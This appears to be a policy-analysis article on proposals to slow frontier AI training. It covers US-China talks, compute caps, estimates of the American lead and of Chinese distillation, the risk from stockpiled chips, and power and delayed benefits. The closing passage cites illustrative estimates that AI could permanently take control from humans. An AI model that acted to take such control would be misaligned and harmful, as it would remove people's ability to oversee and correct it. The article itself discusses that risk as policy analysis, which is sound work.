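On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither arrangement limits training. The next day, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

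The Chinese response to Amodei's essay was also hostile. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had made it easy to read the plan that way, because he called for coordination while also supporting tighter chip controls on China.

Chatham House, a British think tank, considers an enforceable agreement politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States hosts most of the leading companies, so it can regulate them alone and has no incentive to accept foreign limits. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House expects serious international rules only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation.

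The analysis puts hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, well below current plans, so it probably predates the summer's incidents. Those incidents may have helped bring about the dialogue, but they did not change either government's position on limits. China's objection might weaken if inspectors could verify a training run without seeing the weights, but better verification technology would not give Washington a reason to sign.

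American voters are more receptive to limits on training than their president. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. They might still oppose a particular cap once they knew its drawbacks. Congress would also have to overcome Trump's likely veto. 80,000 Hours expects more immediate progress on other measures, such as protecting model weights from theft.

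### Would China take the lead?

The usual objection to one country slowing down is that its rivals would carry on. David Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, argues that every month matters because the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China".

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a different conclusion from similar figures. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

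The 13 months fit the 15-fold annual growth in effective compute used earlier, at which a 16-fold gap takes about 12 months to close.

The Institute for Progress estimate also gives a rough idea of how much a slowdown would cost. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute advantage, then

lead ≈ 13 months × ln(advantage) / ln 16.

The table assumes that only American developers cut their share of compute for capabilities research.

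| American share for capabilities research | Advantage in research compute | Lead before distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 16-fold | 13 months |
| 20% | 4.8-fold | 7 months |
| 5% | 1.2-fold | 1 month |

These are the leads the two sides would eventually settle at, and China would need time to narrow the gap that far. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American developers stopped completely. The United States could also speed up again if it saw China getting close.

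ChinaTalk concludes that restricting compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. That therefore seems right for a cut like Dean and Larsen's, but it would not remain true for long under a 5 per cent limit that only one country observed. The argument also depends on China continuing to learn from American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data that distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. If such defences last, China will fall further behind, but slowing American development will then slow China's less.

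AI Futures Project adds that American companies are far from being able to protect their models from a determined government. If they race to build a very capable model, China could therefore steal it almost immediately. Slower development would help here only if the companies used the time to improve their security.

### Stockpiled chips

Chips keep accumulating while a cap on training is in force, so training could scale up suddenly when the cap ends. AI Futures Project calls this unused potential "dry tinder" and considers it a serious danger under a long international agreement.

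The size of the jump depends heavily on the kind of limit. If a company had to keep capabilities research at 20 per cent of its compute and then returned to 66 per cent, research compute would rise 3.3-fold, whether the limit had lasted one year or five. Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, the largest runs could grow about 500-fold as soon as the cap ended, by returning to the size of Grok 4's training run. If the cap had lasted two years and the world's stock of chips had grown 2.2-fold a year in that time, the largest runs could grow about 2,400-fold.

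Supporters of caps have several replies. Al Ramiah and colleagues include limits on chip production in their proposal, which would keep the stockpile from growing. A government could also raise a cap in stages, but this works only if it is still in control when the limit ends. For an international agreement, AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to deter either side from breaking the agreement and using its stockpile. The most dangerous jump would come after an agreement collapsed, and in that case only limiting production or destroying chips would help much.

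### Power and delayed benefits

Anyone who can decide how much AI training a company may do has great power over it. Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. AI Futures Project replies that a compute limit applies to every frontier developer equally and is fairly easy to check, so officials would find it hard to single out a company they disliked.

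That is a good argument for fixed percentages over case-by-case permission. The group's preferred long-term rule is more vulnerable, as it admits. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1 per cent a month. Three companies at that limit for 17 months would together create a risk of

1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 40 per cent.

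Nobody can measure such a risk precisely, so a biased assessor could change a company's result without leaving any proof.

The same percentage can also affect developers differently. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can easily use 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers. A new company with no product would have to leave most of its chips idle, rent them out or stay below the size at which the rule applied. An exemption for smaller developers would help, but somebody would have to decide which developers qualified. A worldwide authority that could switch off chips would also have far more power than an auditor who reads a company's logs.

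Slowing down would also postpone the benefits of better models. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, a delay of a year or two would mean many more deaths.

Proponents reply that people could go on using existing models, which scientists and businesses have only begun to exploit. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers would get 2.7 times as much compute, so access to those models would probably become cheaper. This answers the worry about today's technology, but it would not help a patient who needs a discovery that only a more capable model could make. For that patient, the case for slowing down depends on Amodei's other claim, that the extra time would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. In figures that AI Futures Project gives "for the sake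 of example", careful pacing lowers the chance of AI permanently taking control from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. If the true reduction were anywhere near that large, a delay of a year or two would clearly be worth it, but the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe.
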